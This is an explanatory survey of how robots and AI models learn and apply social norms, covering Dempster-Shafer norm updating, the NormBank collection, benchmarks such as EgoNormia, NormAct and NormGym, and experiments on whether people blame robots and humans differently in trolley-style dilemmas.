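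For each norm, Pepper stored an interval between 0 (not permitted) and 1 (permitted). A first answer of yes gave [1, 1] and a first answer of no gave [0, 0], so one answer made the robot completely certain. Pepper learned that it couldn't talk quietly in the first library, then that it could in the second, and changed the interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The new midpoint is 0.25, so the first answer counted for more than the second, for no obvious reason.

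The experimenter typed all the answers, and the method assumes that they are correct. Some were strange, such as those for being quiet in an office. Pepper's interval for that norm was [0, 0.5], which apparently means that in one office it was not allowed to be quiet. The researchers left having Pepper use these norms to choose its actions to future work.

### Updating a norm, answer by answer

Pepper's intervals come from a framework that Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, based on Dempster-Shafer theory. This is a mathematical theory of evidence that distinguishes having no evidence from having evidence on both sides. For a permission, the lower end of the interval, α, is the support for the claim that an action is permitted. The upper end, β, is 1 minus the support against it. A robot that knows nothing starts with [0, 1], and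 each answer changes both ends:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (α according to the answer)
new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × (β according to the answer)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot relies on what it already believes and how much on the new answer. If it fully trusts the answer, α and β are both 1 for a yes and both 0 for a no. The designer chooses the weights. Suppose that p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, and that the robot asks five readers whether it may whisper in the library:

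| Answer | New α | New β |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0 | 1 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.200 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.000 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.200 + 0.2 = 0.360 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.000 |
| no | 0.8 × 0.360 + 0 = 0.288 | 0.8 × 1 + 0 = 0.800 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.288 + 0.2 = 0.430 | 0.8 × 0.800 + 0.2 = 0.840 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.430 + 0.2 = 0.544 | 0.8 × 0.840 + 0.2 = 0.872 |

The robot ends with an interval of about [0.54, 0.87], so it treats whispering as probably permitted. The interval contains 0.8, the share of readers who said yes.

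With these weights, later answers count for more. If the one "no" had come first, the robot would have ended with [0.59, 0.92], and if it had come last, with [0.47, 0.80]. Giving later answers more weight is useful when norms are changing, but otherwise it makes the result depend on whom the robot happened to ask last. The designer can prevent this by reducing p₂ as answers accumulate, from 1/2 for the first answer to 1/3 for the second and so on. The robot then ends with [0.67, 0.83] whatever the order of the answers.

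In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) tested the rule on 30 people's judgements about a library and a jogging path. The algorithm kept the two places separate, so it learned that running was acceptable on the path but not in the library. The data came from people's answers to questions, but the researchers also intend the rule to be used with observations, where seeing someone read would count as a yes for reading. This is reasonable for permissions, because people mostly do what they are allowed to do, but seeing a child run in the library would also count as a yes for running there.

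With fixed weights and fully trusted answers, the width of the interval depends only on the number of answers, so it shows how much evidence the robot has. Disagreement among people affects where the interval lies. Sarathy and colleagues write that the uncertainty left at the end reflects imperfect agreement, but five yeses would give [0.67, 1], which is exactly as wide as the interval in the example. In their own simulation, based on survey answers, everyone accepted reading in the library and 42% accepted talking, yet both intervals were 0.37 wide ([0.63, 1.0] for reading and [0.27, 0.64] for talking).

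A second agent in the same simulation was unsure where it was as it moved from the library into a boardroom, where everyone accepted talking. It counted what it observed near the door as evidence about both rooms, which made it more confident than the first agent but less accurate. Its interval for talking in the library, [0.57, 0.78], was narrower than the first agent's but didn't contain the true figure of 0.42.

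### Does a system that behaves correctly have any norms?

Malle and colleagues complain that most learning methods produce correct behaviour without any representation of a norm, which causes practical problems. Suppose a hospital robot delivering medicine stops to answer a patient's question, and a nurse asks why. If the robot learned only from rewards, it can't say that it had to choose between answering patients and delivering medicine on time. The nurse therefore can't tell it which norm matters more, and can only reward or punish what it did.

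The objection applies to some methods more than others. Pepper stores a separate entry for each action in each kind of room, so it could report that talking loudly is not permitted in libraries. The neural network that chooses Robby's actions contains no explicit norms, but the program that calculates its rewards does, and could identify the norm that Robby broke by leaving without paying. According to Malle and colleagues, Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithms learn explicit norms from observed behaviour, and can therefore detect conflicts between norms and try to resolve them.

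An explicit rule can still be wrong about what people demand. A robot on the beach could learn the rule "when it is hot, eat ice cream", state it clearly and notice that it conflicts with a rule against eating on duty, but it would have mistaken a desire for a norm. Explicit rules make such mistakes easier for people to find and correct, but a robot needs better evidence to avoid them.

### Combining built-in norms with learning

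Because observation provides little evidence about some norms, Malle and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a hybrid approach was safest. Designers would give a robot an initial set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot would then revise these and learn new ones. It would also start with estimates of how many people follow each norm, because it could rarely work these out from observation alone.

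In 2020, Malle and colleagues described how a robot such as a nurse's assistant could learn the norms of its community. Researchers first ask members of the community to list the norms for each context, then show other members a set of possible norms and ask which ones apply. These are the same two tasks as in the memory experiments, and early versions with 80 and 100 participants gave similar results.

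The second task is necessary because people forget to mention norms they accept. In the 2017 data, only 32% of people listed using computers as allowed in a library, but when researchers asked about the library's seven most commonly listed permissions, people accepted them 99% of the time. For a hospital, the researchers would also consult training materials and interview staff. The result is a *Starting Norm Base*, which is meant to be incomplete.

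The robot then improves it by playing a *Norm Learning Game*. A teacher gives it a situation and a task, such as taking medicine to a patient's room. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistake:

- The robot may be wrong about the context, in which case the teacher tells it where it is.
- It may lack a norm, such as asking the chief physician's permission before collecting pain medication.
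- It may know the norms but give one of them the wrong strength, for example by entering a room without first announcing itself.

The robot can also learn exceptions. It might start with a norm of being quiet in patients' rooms, then learn to answer when a patient asks it something.

The game is a good way to teach prohibitions. A robot can propose a forbidden action and learn that it is forbidden without doing any harm, whereas in a real hospital somebody would have to break the rule for the robot to learn this. But the robot will learn only about the actions it proposes. If it never suggests reading a patient's chart aloud in the corridor, no teacher will tell it not to.

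Malle and colleagues also differ from Tomic and colleagues about rewards. They would penalise violations but not reward compliance, because a robot could otherwise collect endless rewards for not crashing into objects. They would treat efficiency as one more norm, perhaps a mild one, so that teachers can say how much it matters compared with politeness. They had not fully tested the method when they published it. They planned to start with text and then use virtual reality before letting a physical robot work among people.

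### Bad teachers and disagreement

A robot can learn the wrong things from the people around it. Malle and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016, and Chappie, a film robot raised by criminals. They reply that children have bad teachers too, and that we must trust communities to make up for them. This is only partly reassuring, because a child hears from many people over many years, while a robot in a shop might hear mostly from bored teenagers. If a company's robots share what they learn, one successful prank could affect all of them.

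Built-in norms offer some protection if the robot can't unlearn the most important ones. The robot could also give less weight to unreliable people. The framework of Sarathy and colleagues allows this because it attaches a measure of reliability to each source. In the library example, a prankster whose answers had a p₂ of 0.02 would have to give about eleven answers to move the interval as far as one ordinary reader does. But somebody has to decide who is unreliable. If the robot trusts people less when they disagree with the majority, it will learn to ignore not only pranksters but also minorities and anyone who notices that a norm has changed.

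Honest teachers disagree as well. If half the readers in a library say that talking is permitted, some may be thinking of the checkout desk and others of the reading room. The robot should then learn a separate norm for each place. If they all mean the reading room, the community may have no settled norm about talking there. The update rule gives an interval around 0.5 in both cases, so the robot can't tell from this interval whether to look for a finer distinction between contexts or to accept that people disagree.

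A robot could ask people what they had in mind. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot look for inconsistencies in the feedback from all its teachers, point them out and ask for clarification. They add that this could lead people to notice biases or contradictions in their own norms and discuss them. If people still disagree, whose norms the robot should learn is an ethical question, and averaging their answers would only hide that question.

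## Do language and vision models already know the norms a robot needs?

Asking people about every norm is slow, and language models might already have learned many of them, because they learn to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and people have written a great deal about how to behave in queues, libraries and hospitals. Vision-language models also accept images or video, so they might recognise where a norm applies.

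In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought that programs could classify objects but could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as a particular person in a particular role doing something in a particular place. Some of these relations only become apparent over time, and testing every possible relation in a scene would take too much computation.

A robot with a good model can still break a norm. The model might give the wrong norm, or give the right one when asked but fail to connect it with what the camera shows. The robot might also have the right norm for the scene and not follow it. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models are good at stating familiar norms, less good at recognising when they apply, and poor at acting on them when nobody mentions them.

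### Norms collected as text

Researchers first gathered norms by asking people to write them down. The 2020 collection Social Chemistry 101 paired everyday situations with rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues then used such collections to train Delphi, a language model released in 2021 that judged any action a user typed in.

Delphi tended to assume the most typical context. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that it rejected breathing heavily and asking people about their sex lives, even though runners breathe heavily on a track and doctors ask such questions at routine check-ups. A fuller study by Jiang and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, presents Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States. They reported that it handled new situations better than ordinary language models did, but had limited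 cultural awareness and pervasive biases.

Ziems and colleagues built NormBank, a collection of about 155,000 norms, each recorded with its context. They used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest roles and behaviours for each setting. Online workers then described when a behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected.

One of the behaviours is drinking coffee. It is expected when the person is a customer in a café, but it breaks a norm when the person is a barista on shift in the same café or a child in a classroom. The label therefore depends on the setting, the role and the behaviour together.

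Considering each feature separately doesn't always give the right label. Ziems and colleagues note that it is usually acceptable for people to drink soda while working, and for waiters to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. This is a problem for a robot in which each feature of a scene activates its own norms, because neither "waiter" nor "working" alone would activate the prohibition.

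NormBank's labels also combine how common a behaviour is with whether it is required or forbidden. "Expected" covers both duties and very likely behaviour, and "unexpected" covers both forbidden behaviour and behaviour that is merely very rare. Drinking coffee in a café is expected but not required, so a robot that treated every "expected" behaviour as a duty might pressure someone who had only come in to meet a friend to drink coffee.

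The entries vary in quality too. Independent judges rated 82.5% of a sample as sensible, but a majority of the judges considered only about half fully correct.

### Recognising a norm in a scene

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared five models with people on thirty stories in text and thirty in images. The models did better on the text, where the writer has already picked out the details that matter, than on the images, where the viewer has to find them. All five models had difficulty with complex norms.

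Video from a camera on someone's head is closer to what a robot sees. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions, based on such videos, about what the wearer should do next. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. A model has to choose the best of five actions and the best of five justifications. People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, compared with 25.3% for always giving the same answer. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave a best score of 45%, so newer models had already raised it.

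Rezaei and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception.

Some of these errors may be faults in the answer key. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's preferred actions, mainly because these gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For example, when the wearer is halfway through mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings, but the annotators thought the wearer should finish the current strip.

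In their own test, a model watches about five seconds of video, proposes actions without a list of options to choose from, and supports them with reasons and visible facts. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the result matches what human annotators wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest among the twelve models in the main comparison, at 0.385. The newer GPT-5.4 reached 0.553, but it had the annotators' full instructions.

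A low score on this test does not necessarily mean bad judgement, because often there is no single right action. When three other people each suggested one action per clip for 30 of the clips, their suggestions averaged only 0.257 when compared with the annotators' actions. On the same measure, GPT-5.1 scored 0.386 over the full set of clips. Two trained annotators agreed more about which actions were reasonable (0.81) than about which one to choose (0.61).

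Gemini 3 Flash appears to have beaten the best earlier score on EgoNormia, but this is not clear evidence of progress from one Gemini model to the next. In *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it chose the right action on 66.9% of 543 EgoNormia questions. *EgoGapBench* did not also require the right justification, and its selection of questions was probably easier than the full set. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, chose the right action on 56.7% of the selection, compared with 45.1% of the full set. Gemini 3 Flash beat GPT-4o by about 10 points on the selection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had beaten it by about 14 on the full set.

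Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something another person in the video was doing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that action 51.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4%. When the new option came from an unrelated video, accuracy was still 62.6%, so the problem was the other person's action and not just the extra option.

Their main test of this confusion has 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs, in which a model must choose an action for someone standing where the camera is. One photograph was taken from the umpire's position behind home plate at a baseball game. Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose to hold the bat ready, which is what the batter was doing. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.1%, compared with about 30% for guessing and 94.5% for a single human annotator who answered 200 of the questions. GPT-5.4 got 94.3% right when the correct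 response was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% when it was to act.

These results mean the 2019 judgement by Malle and colleagues no longer holds as stated. Current models can often recognise that a photograph shows a batter at the plate, which is a relation between a person, a role and a place. They are much less reliable at identifying their own role. This matters because norms differ by role, and a robot waiter that copied the diners around it would wait to be served instead of serving them.

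### Acting on a norm that nobody mentions

The models in these tests only had to pick or describe an action. *NormAct*, the benchmark that leaves the norm out of the instructions, requires models to plan a task in a simulated world. It tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In each of 550 scenarios, such as crossing a road or using a shared object, the model received a first-person view, a goal and a list of available actions.

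Overall, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. When the instructions stated the rule, the planners followed it in 63.8% of trials. For example, they respected private rooms in 71.3% of trials with the rule stated, up from 0.7% without it.

The planners never washed a used dish or returned a shared object unless something in the instructions prompted them to. They may have failed to recognize that these norms applied, or they may have treated the instructions as a complete list of what the user wanted, which would make returning the object an unrequested extra. A person told to "write this down" would still return the pen they borrowed to do it.

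To find out what was missing, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Extra information | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a second model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
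| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Norms from NormBank made almost no difference, but a description of the scene that mentioned no norms helped nearly as much as the rule. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro already had the general knowledge and failed to apply it to the scene. However, a person wrote each description and included only the facts that mattered. Picking out the dirty mug and the sink beside it is already a large part of recognising the norm. The researchers also did not check whether the five norms from NormBank were relevant. Retrieval can work better when the examples resemble the scene. Rezaei and colleagues gave models similar cases from EgoNormia, which raised scores by about 10% on new EgoNormia questions and nearly doubled them on videos of robots.

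The second model in the table, NormPredictor, is a small vision-language model that uses an image of the scene to suggest a norm before Gemini 3 Pro plans. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenarios. When NormPredictor had no image, Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal and followed the norm in only 15.8% of scenarios, so the useful hints came from the scene as well as the task. A robot could use such a model to suggest norms, though a wrong hint could also mislead a planner that would otherwise have behaved well.

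Stating the rule to the planners reduced failures to identify the norm from 47.3% of trials to 12.5%. But failures in which a planner gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to pursue the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. For example, a robot might stay out of a private room but never deliver its parcel.

These figures come from a simulation in which a planner can ask permission or pick up an object with a single command. A physical robot would also have to cope with noisy sensors and clumsy movements, so its failure rate could well be higher. On the other hand, developers have since released newer models than the three in this test.

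### Norms that no model could have read about

Some of a community's norms are not written down anywhere. A care home might have a rule about who sits where when the television is on, and a new robot could learn it only by being there. *NormGym* tests this kind of learning in a simple grid world, where a newcomer does not know the arbitrary norm in force. The newcomer spends 200 steps among other agents, each of which gets a public red cross when it breaks the norm. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

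Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of these tasks. It scored 95.7% when norm violations did not count, so it could usually complete the tasks themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when it knew the norm from the start, so its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The human score was 88.0%, but an average person would probably score lower, because fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25 and the researchers counted only the best performance on each norm.

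The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing other agents break the norm, and almost nothing from seeing them comply. A robot that learned this way would have to offend people to learn their norms. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that would have broken this supposed norm go unsanctioned, but revised its conclusion only after it was sanctioned itself. People said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

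The models were better at separating norms from habits. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored perfectly on six of the eight.

### Wording and culture

A model's behaviour depends partly on how people phrase its instructions. Li and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that asked for separate facts, reasons and actions. The second raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.364 to 0.385 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.336 to 0.321. Mentioning norms has a much larger effect. In *NormAct*, naming a broad category such as traffic rules raised compliance across the three planners from 24.7% to 43.9%.

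A designer could therefore add a permanent reminder to a robot's instructions, but a general reminder to follow social norms might help less than the ones in this experiment. Those named the category that fitted each scene, which someone had to identify first. When Jung and colleagues told models not to choose what another person was doing, the models improved but still scored far below the human annotator.

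Cultural skew is harder to correct with a prompt. The workers who wrote NormBank all lived in the United States. One of them, who apparently knew a Cambodian ceremony called Pithi Srang Preah, wrote that people normally honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year. Another, who did not know the ceremony, marked this as unexpected. A model that learned from the second worker's entry would give a confident but wrong answer about Cambodia.

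Many benchmarks have a similar limitation. The videos in EgoNormia cover a range of cultures, but each question has only one best action, which two validators had to agree on. *NormAct* acknowledges that its categories of norms are not culturally universal. *NormViz* (2026) is designed for norms across global cultures. Its developers used a language model to remove from their training data any norm that meant the same as one in the test, even if it was worded differently. Without this step, a model might score highly only because it had memorised the answers.

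### Can anyone inspect a norm inside a network?

Suppose a hospital robot keeps entering patients' rooms without knocking. If the robot stored an explicit norm about knocking, an engineer could find and correct it. In a neural network, whatever the model has learned about knocking is spread across billions of numerical weights that also affect everything else it does. The engineer can't look up the norm, which is a reason to deny that the network represents it in any useful sense.

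The opposing view is that we should judge a representation by what it enables an agent to do. Nobody can find "knock first" in a nurse's brain either, but we still say nurses know the norm if they can state it, apply it in new rooms and change their behaviour when the ward changes its rules. Language models can do some of this. GPT-5.6 Sol followed most of the arbitrary norms in *NormGym* once it knew them, even on floor plans it had not seen.

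The comparison with the nurse is weaker for correction. A nurse remembers being told to knock, but a model that reads the rule in its instructions follows it only while the rule is there. Changing the model's weights can have side effects. Jung and colleagues trained Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, on an existing first-person dataset. Its score on their test fell from 51.7% to 18.4%, while its score on a test of scene understanding hardly changed, so a developer who ran only the second test would have missed the drop.

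Even training for the specific problem can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. After Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 on questions like their own, its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 75.2%. On the questions with four options, it chose another person's action less often (down from 69.4% to 14.9%) but chose actions that were impossible from the camera's position more often (up from 6.3% to 23.0%).

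Asking the model for its reasons helps only somewhat. In one of Li and colleagues' videos, the wearer holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player. A small Qwen model suggested serving it, which was roughly right, but its reasons were about keeping a rally going and had little to do with the scene. Li and colleagues' format exposes such mistakes by linking each action to reasons and each reason to facts. It still can't show that the stated reasons produced the action, because the model generates both.

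A robot could instead keep its norms as sentences outside the network. The models in *NormGym* had to write down what they thought the norm was, and anyone who read GPT-5.6 Sol's note about keeping a distance could have corrected it long before the sanction did. NormPredictor's hints are also plain sentences, which let people check all 550 of them. An engineer can edit a sentence without retraining anything, but the robot may still ignore it. The planners in *NormAct* broke the rule in more than a third of trials even when it was written in their instructions.

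## Do people hold robots to the same norms as other people?

Designers who collect norms for a hospital or library robot usually ask what people should do there. The answers are useful only if people would demand the same of a robot. Psychologists have tested this mainly with stories in which an agent must either sacrifice one person or let several others die. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) uses a typical one. In a coal mine, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a railway switch when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If the repairman or robot diverts it onto a side rail, the four will live, but the train will kill a single miner working there with a headset on.

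Each participant reads about one agent and one decision. Partway through the story, participants say whether it would be morally permissible to divert the train. Then they learn what the agent did and rate how much blame the agent deserves, on a slider from "no blame at all" to "the most blame possible". In other versions, participants judge whether the decision was morally wrong. The permissibility question is about a norm, but blame also depends on the agent's reasons and abilities, so people could apply the same norm to a robot and a person and still blame them differently.

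### The original finding and its replications

Malle and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind in 2015, from two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Zhang, Wu and colleagues summarise the results in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), and also credit them to a 2016 paper by Voiklis and colleagues. Participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer called it wrong when a robot made it. They blamed a human considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed a robot almost equally for either.

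The difference between what people would permit a robot and a human to do was never large. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed data from 127 participants in the first experiment and found that 73.5% would permit the robot to divert the train, compared with 65.4% for the human. In a sample this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. They add that in later, unpublished US replications, the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable.

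*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three more experiments with almost 2,000 online workers, and none of them reliably showed the difference in wrongness either. In the third, 24% thought the robot was wrong to refrain and 18% thought it was wrong to act, while the figures for the human were 20% and 25%. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

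The results for blame have replicated more consistently, though not in every experiment. In the first of the 2016 experiments, people blamed the human more for acting and the robot more for refraining. The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not reproduce this. In the third, the agent could open a chute to drop a heavy cart onto the tracks. When the story had no pictures, people blamed the human far more for opening the chute than for leaving it shut, and blamed the robot equally for both. Malle and Scheutz report a p-value of .031 for this result, but their test statistic corresponds to about .06 on the usual two-sided test.

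Komatsu and colleagues cite a larger series of studies by Scheutz and Malle, with over 3,000 US participants, in which the choice between acting and refraining changed blame more for a human than for a robot. The average effect was d = 0.25, where d is this difference between human and robot divided by the spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

An earlier study by Komatsu did not find this pattern in Japan, but its methods differed from those of the American studies in several ways. The 2021 experiments used a carefully matched translation. The first used the switch story with 503 Japanese participants, and the second used the chute story with 786 Japanese students and 499 American online workers. This time, the Japanese participants blamed a robot more than a human for refraining. The table shows average blame, with two of the 2016 results for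 comparison.

| | Human acted | Robot acted | Human refrained | Robot refrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, US, switch | 47.9 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, US, chute | 53.0 | 26.4 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 38.3 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan and US, chute | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.3 | 23.7 |

In the last row, the difference in blame between a robot and a human who refrain has an effect size of 0.36. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the robot would give more blame than a randomly chosen person judging the human about 60% of the time. The effect was larger among the Japanese (0.42) than among the Americans (0.24), and it was not significant among the Americans alone. For the same story, the effect was about 0.43 in earlier American samples, so the low figure may be due to chance.

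### People who refuse to blame a robot

In the 2016 results in the table, people blamed the robot much less than the human for acting and only slightly more for refraining. In the 2021 results, they blamed the robot about as much as the human for acting and clearly more for refraining.

One likely reason is that the 2016 averages include people who reject the idea of blaming a robot, while Komatsu and colleagues left them out. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of participants said in their explanations that a machine was not a proper target of blame. People who hold this view typically say that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows its programming, so the programmers deserve the blame. Many of them set the blame slider to zero.

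By a rough calculation, if all 35.5% had chosen zero, leaving them out would raise the robot's averages in the first row from 24.0 to about 37 for acting and from 31.4 to about 49 for refraining. The robot would then get somewhat less blame than the human for acting and much more for refraining, which is closer to the 2021 results. Malle and Scheutz found that the overall pattern held when they excluded these participants, but a claim such as "people blame robots more for doing nothing" still depends partly on whose answers are included.

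Leaving people out can bias the comparison, because it removes them only from the group that judged the robot. Those who would have refused to blame a robot remain in the group that judged the human. If they are generally lenient, the remaining judges of the robot will be harsher on average. That alone should raise the robot's blame for both acting and refraining, so it does not easily explain a difference found only for refraining. In the second 2016 experiment, however, participants rejected the premise more often when the agent had refrained (27.6%) than when it had acted (22.0%). If that happens in other samples too, excluding these participants could inflate blame especially for refraining.

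Far fewer people object to applying norms to a robot than to blaming it. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, fewer than 5% of those who read about a robot rejected the permissibility question as inapplicable to it, while 16.7% of the Japanese and 23.8% of the Americans rejected the question about blame. Many people evidently think that there are things a robot should and should not do, even though they don't think it can deserve blame.

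### How much depends on the wording

Zhang and colleagues did not find the pattern in a study of 195 undergraduates, who read about either a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program". The students blamed the program more than the worker (averages of 44.0 and 31.6) whatever it did, but considered the same actions permissible for both. In a second experiment, 194 students read about pushing somebody off a footbridge to stop a trolley. They judged pushing more harshly than not pushing, and it made no difference who did it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction strong enough to stop people from considering what kind of agent is responsible.

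Oddly, though, the students in the first experiment did not blame even the human more for acting than for refraining. The wording of the story may explain this. Malle and Scheutz had found that the difference between humans and robots disappeared when the story said that the agent decided to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of switching it "onto the side rail". Zhang and colleagues describe their own story in similar terms, as directing the trolley toward the single person. If their participants read those words, Malle and Scheutz would not have expected a difference between the agents. An effect that disappears when the story mentions the victim may be real, but it is an unreliable basis for predicting how people would react to an actual death.

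### A pilot, a drone and an AI

Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) used a military dilemma instead of one set in a mine. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent had to decide whether to launch or cancel a missile strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but risk a child's life. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) reports that participants blamed the pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either decision.

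This reverses the result for humans in the mine, where people blame a person more for causing a death. Here they blame the pilot more for refusing to risk one, probably because the pilot has orders. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, notes that the story included a command to launch, and that people blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying it. The original researchers suggest that people are less inclined to see an AI as part of a social structure. A pilot who launches can point to the chain of command, while one who cancels has let down superiors and comrades. An AI given the same order does not seem to owe obedience in quite that way.

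According to Gall and Stanton, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% were comfortable doing so about the drone. The researchers thought that "drone" might bring to mind a passive metal device, in which case people's willingness to judge a machine depends partly on its name.

### What the robot looks like

The phrase "state-of-the-art repair robot" doesn't describe the robot's appearance, so Malle and Scheutz added drawings to their 2016 stories. Some participants saw a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one, with the same text. A third group read about an AI, drawn as a stationary machine. In two of the three experiments, only the mechanical robot received a pattern of blame that differed from the human's. In the first experiment, people gave the mechanical robot 7.4 points more blame for refraining than for acting, while the humanoid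 robot received 10.3 points less blame for refraining than for acting. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find such a sacrifice more acceptable in a robot only if it looks like a machine.

The evidence that people judge a robot more like a human when it looks more human is weaker than it sounds. Judgments of the mechanical robot differed reliably from judgments of the human, and judgments of the humanoid robot did not, but when Malle and Scheutz compared the two robots directly, the difference was not significant (p = .11). The AI is also hard to explain, since it looked the least human, yet people blamed it much as they blamed the human. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people who have no clear idea of an AI fall back on what would be right or wrong in general. That does not fit well with the military story, where people did treat an AI differently from a human.

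Photographs give a different result from drawings. People tend to find robots creepy when they look almost but not quite human, an effect known as the *uncanny valley*. *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021) extended this idea to moral judgement, using pictures of robots' faces. According to Laakasuo, people in that study considered the decisions of more human-like robots less moral, whatever the robots decided. In his own experiment, 624 participants saw a full-body photograph of a human or one of four robots and rated how moral its decisions were in several dilemmas similar to the footbridge dilemma. They condemned creepy robots more than a human or pleasant-looking robots for making a sacrifice, but approved of them more for refusing to make it.

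A humanoid appearance might lead people to treat a robot like a person, or it might make them trust its judgement less. The studies differ in too many ways to settle this, since Malle and Scheutz asked about blame in a fairly mild dilemma and Laakasuo asked how moral a decision was in more disturbing ones. Either way, appearance probably matters much less than conduct. Judging from Laakasuo's test statistics, the decision explained at least 38% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, while differences in its effect across appearances explained less than 2%. The effect of creepiness did not appear in a second study, which used only a symbolic picture of each agent's face.

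### Why would people judge them differently?

People might blame a robot for leaving the train alone because they hold robots to a different norm, such as a duty to save as many lives as possible. Or they might apply the same norm to robots and people but find a person's refusal easier to justify, because they can imagine how hard it would be to kill somebody. They might also assume the robot thought differently, for example that it coldly calculated the number of deaths and felt no horror at them.

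Some evidence from Japan supports the idea that people hold robots to a different norm. In the story of the chute, 50.6% of the Japanese participants would permit the robot to act, compared with 39.7% for the human. The Americans answered about the same for both, with 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this difference from research on *relational mobility*, the ease with which people can leave old relationships and form new ones. Sacrificing somebody may seem worse where people keep the same relationships for life, as is more common in Japan, but a robot has no such relationships to damage. The comparison is flawed because the Japanese were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were online workers averaging almost 37. The prediction failed in the story of the switch, where the gap between robot and human was about as large in Japan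 as in the original American data.

A difference in norms can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese and American samples showed the same pattern of blame. Komatsu and colleagues also separately analyzed people who had called the action permissible and then learned that the agent refrained. These people blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human (an effect size of 0.53), with nearly identical figures in the two countries. They seem to have applied the same norm to both agents and still blamed the robot more.

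But Komatsu and colleagues go too far in saying that these participants saw refraining as a norm violation. Someone can think that an agent *may* open the chute without thinking that it *must*. A participant who believes that opening it is optional for a person but obligatory for a robot would call it permissible for both. The robot's extra blame might therefore come from breaking a prescription that applies only to robots, which the permissibility question doesn't measure. Researchers could test this by asking participants whether the agent should open the chute, and how strongly.

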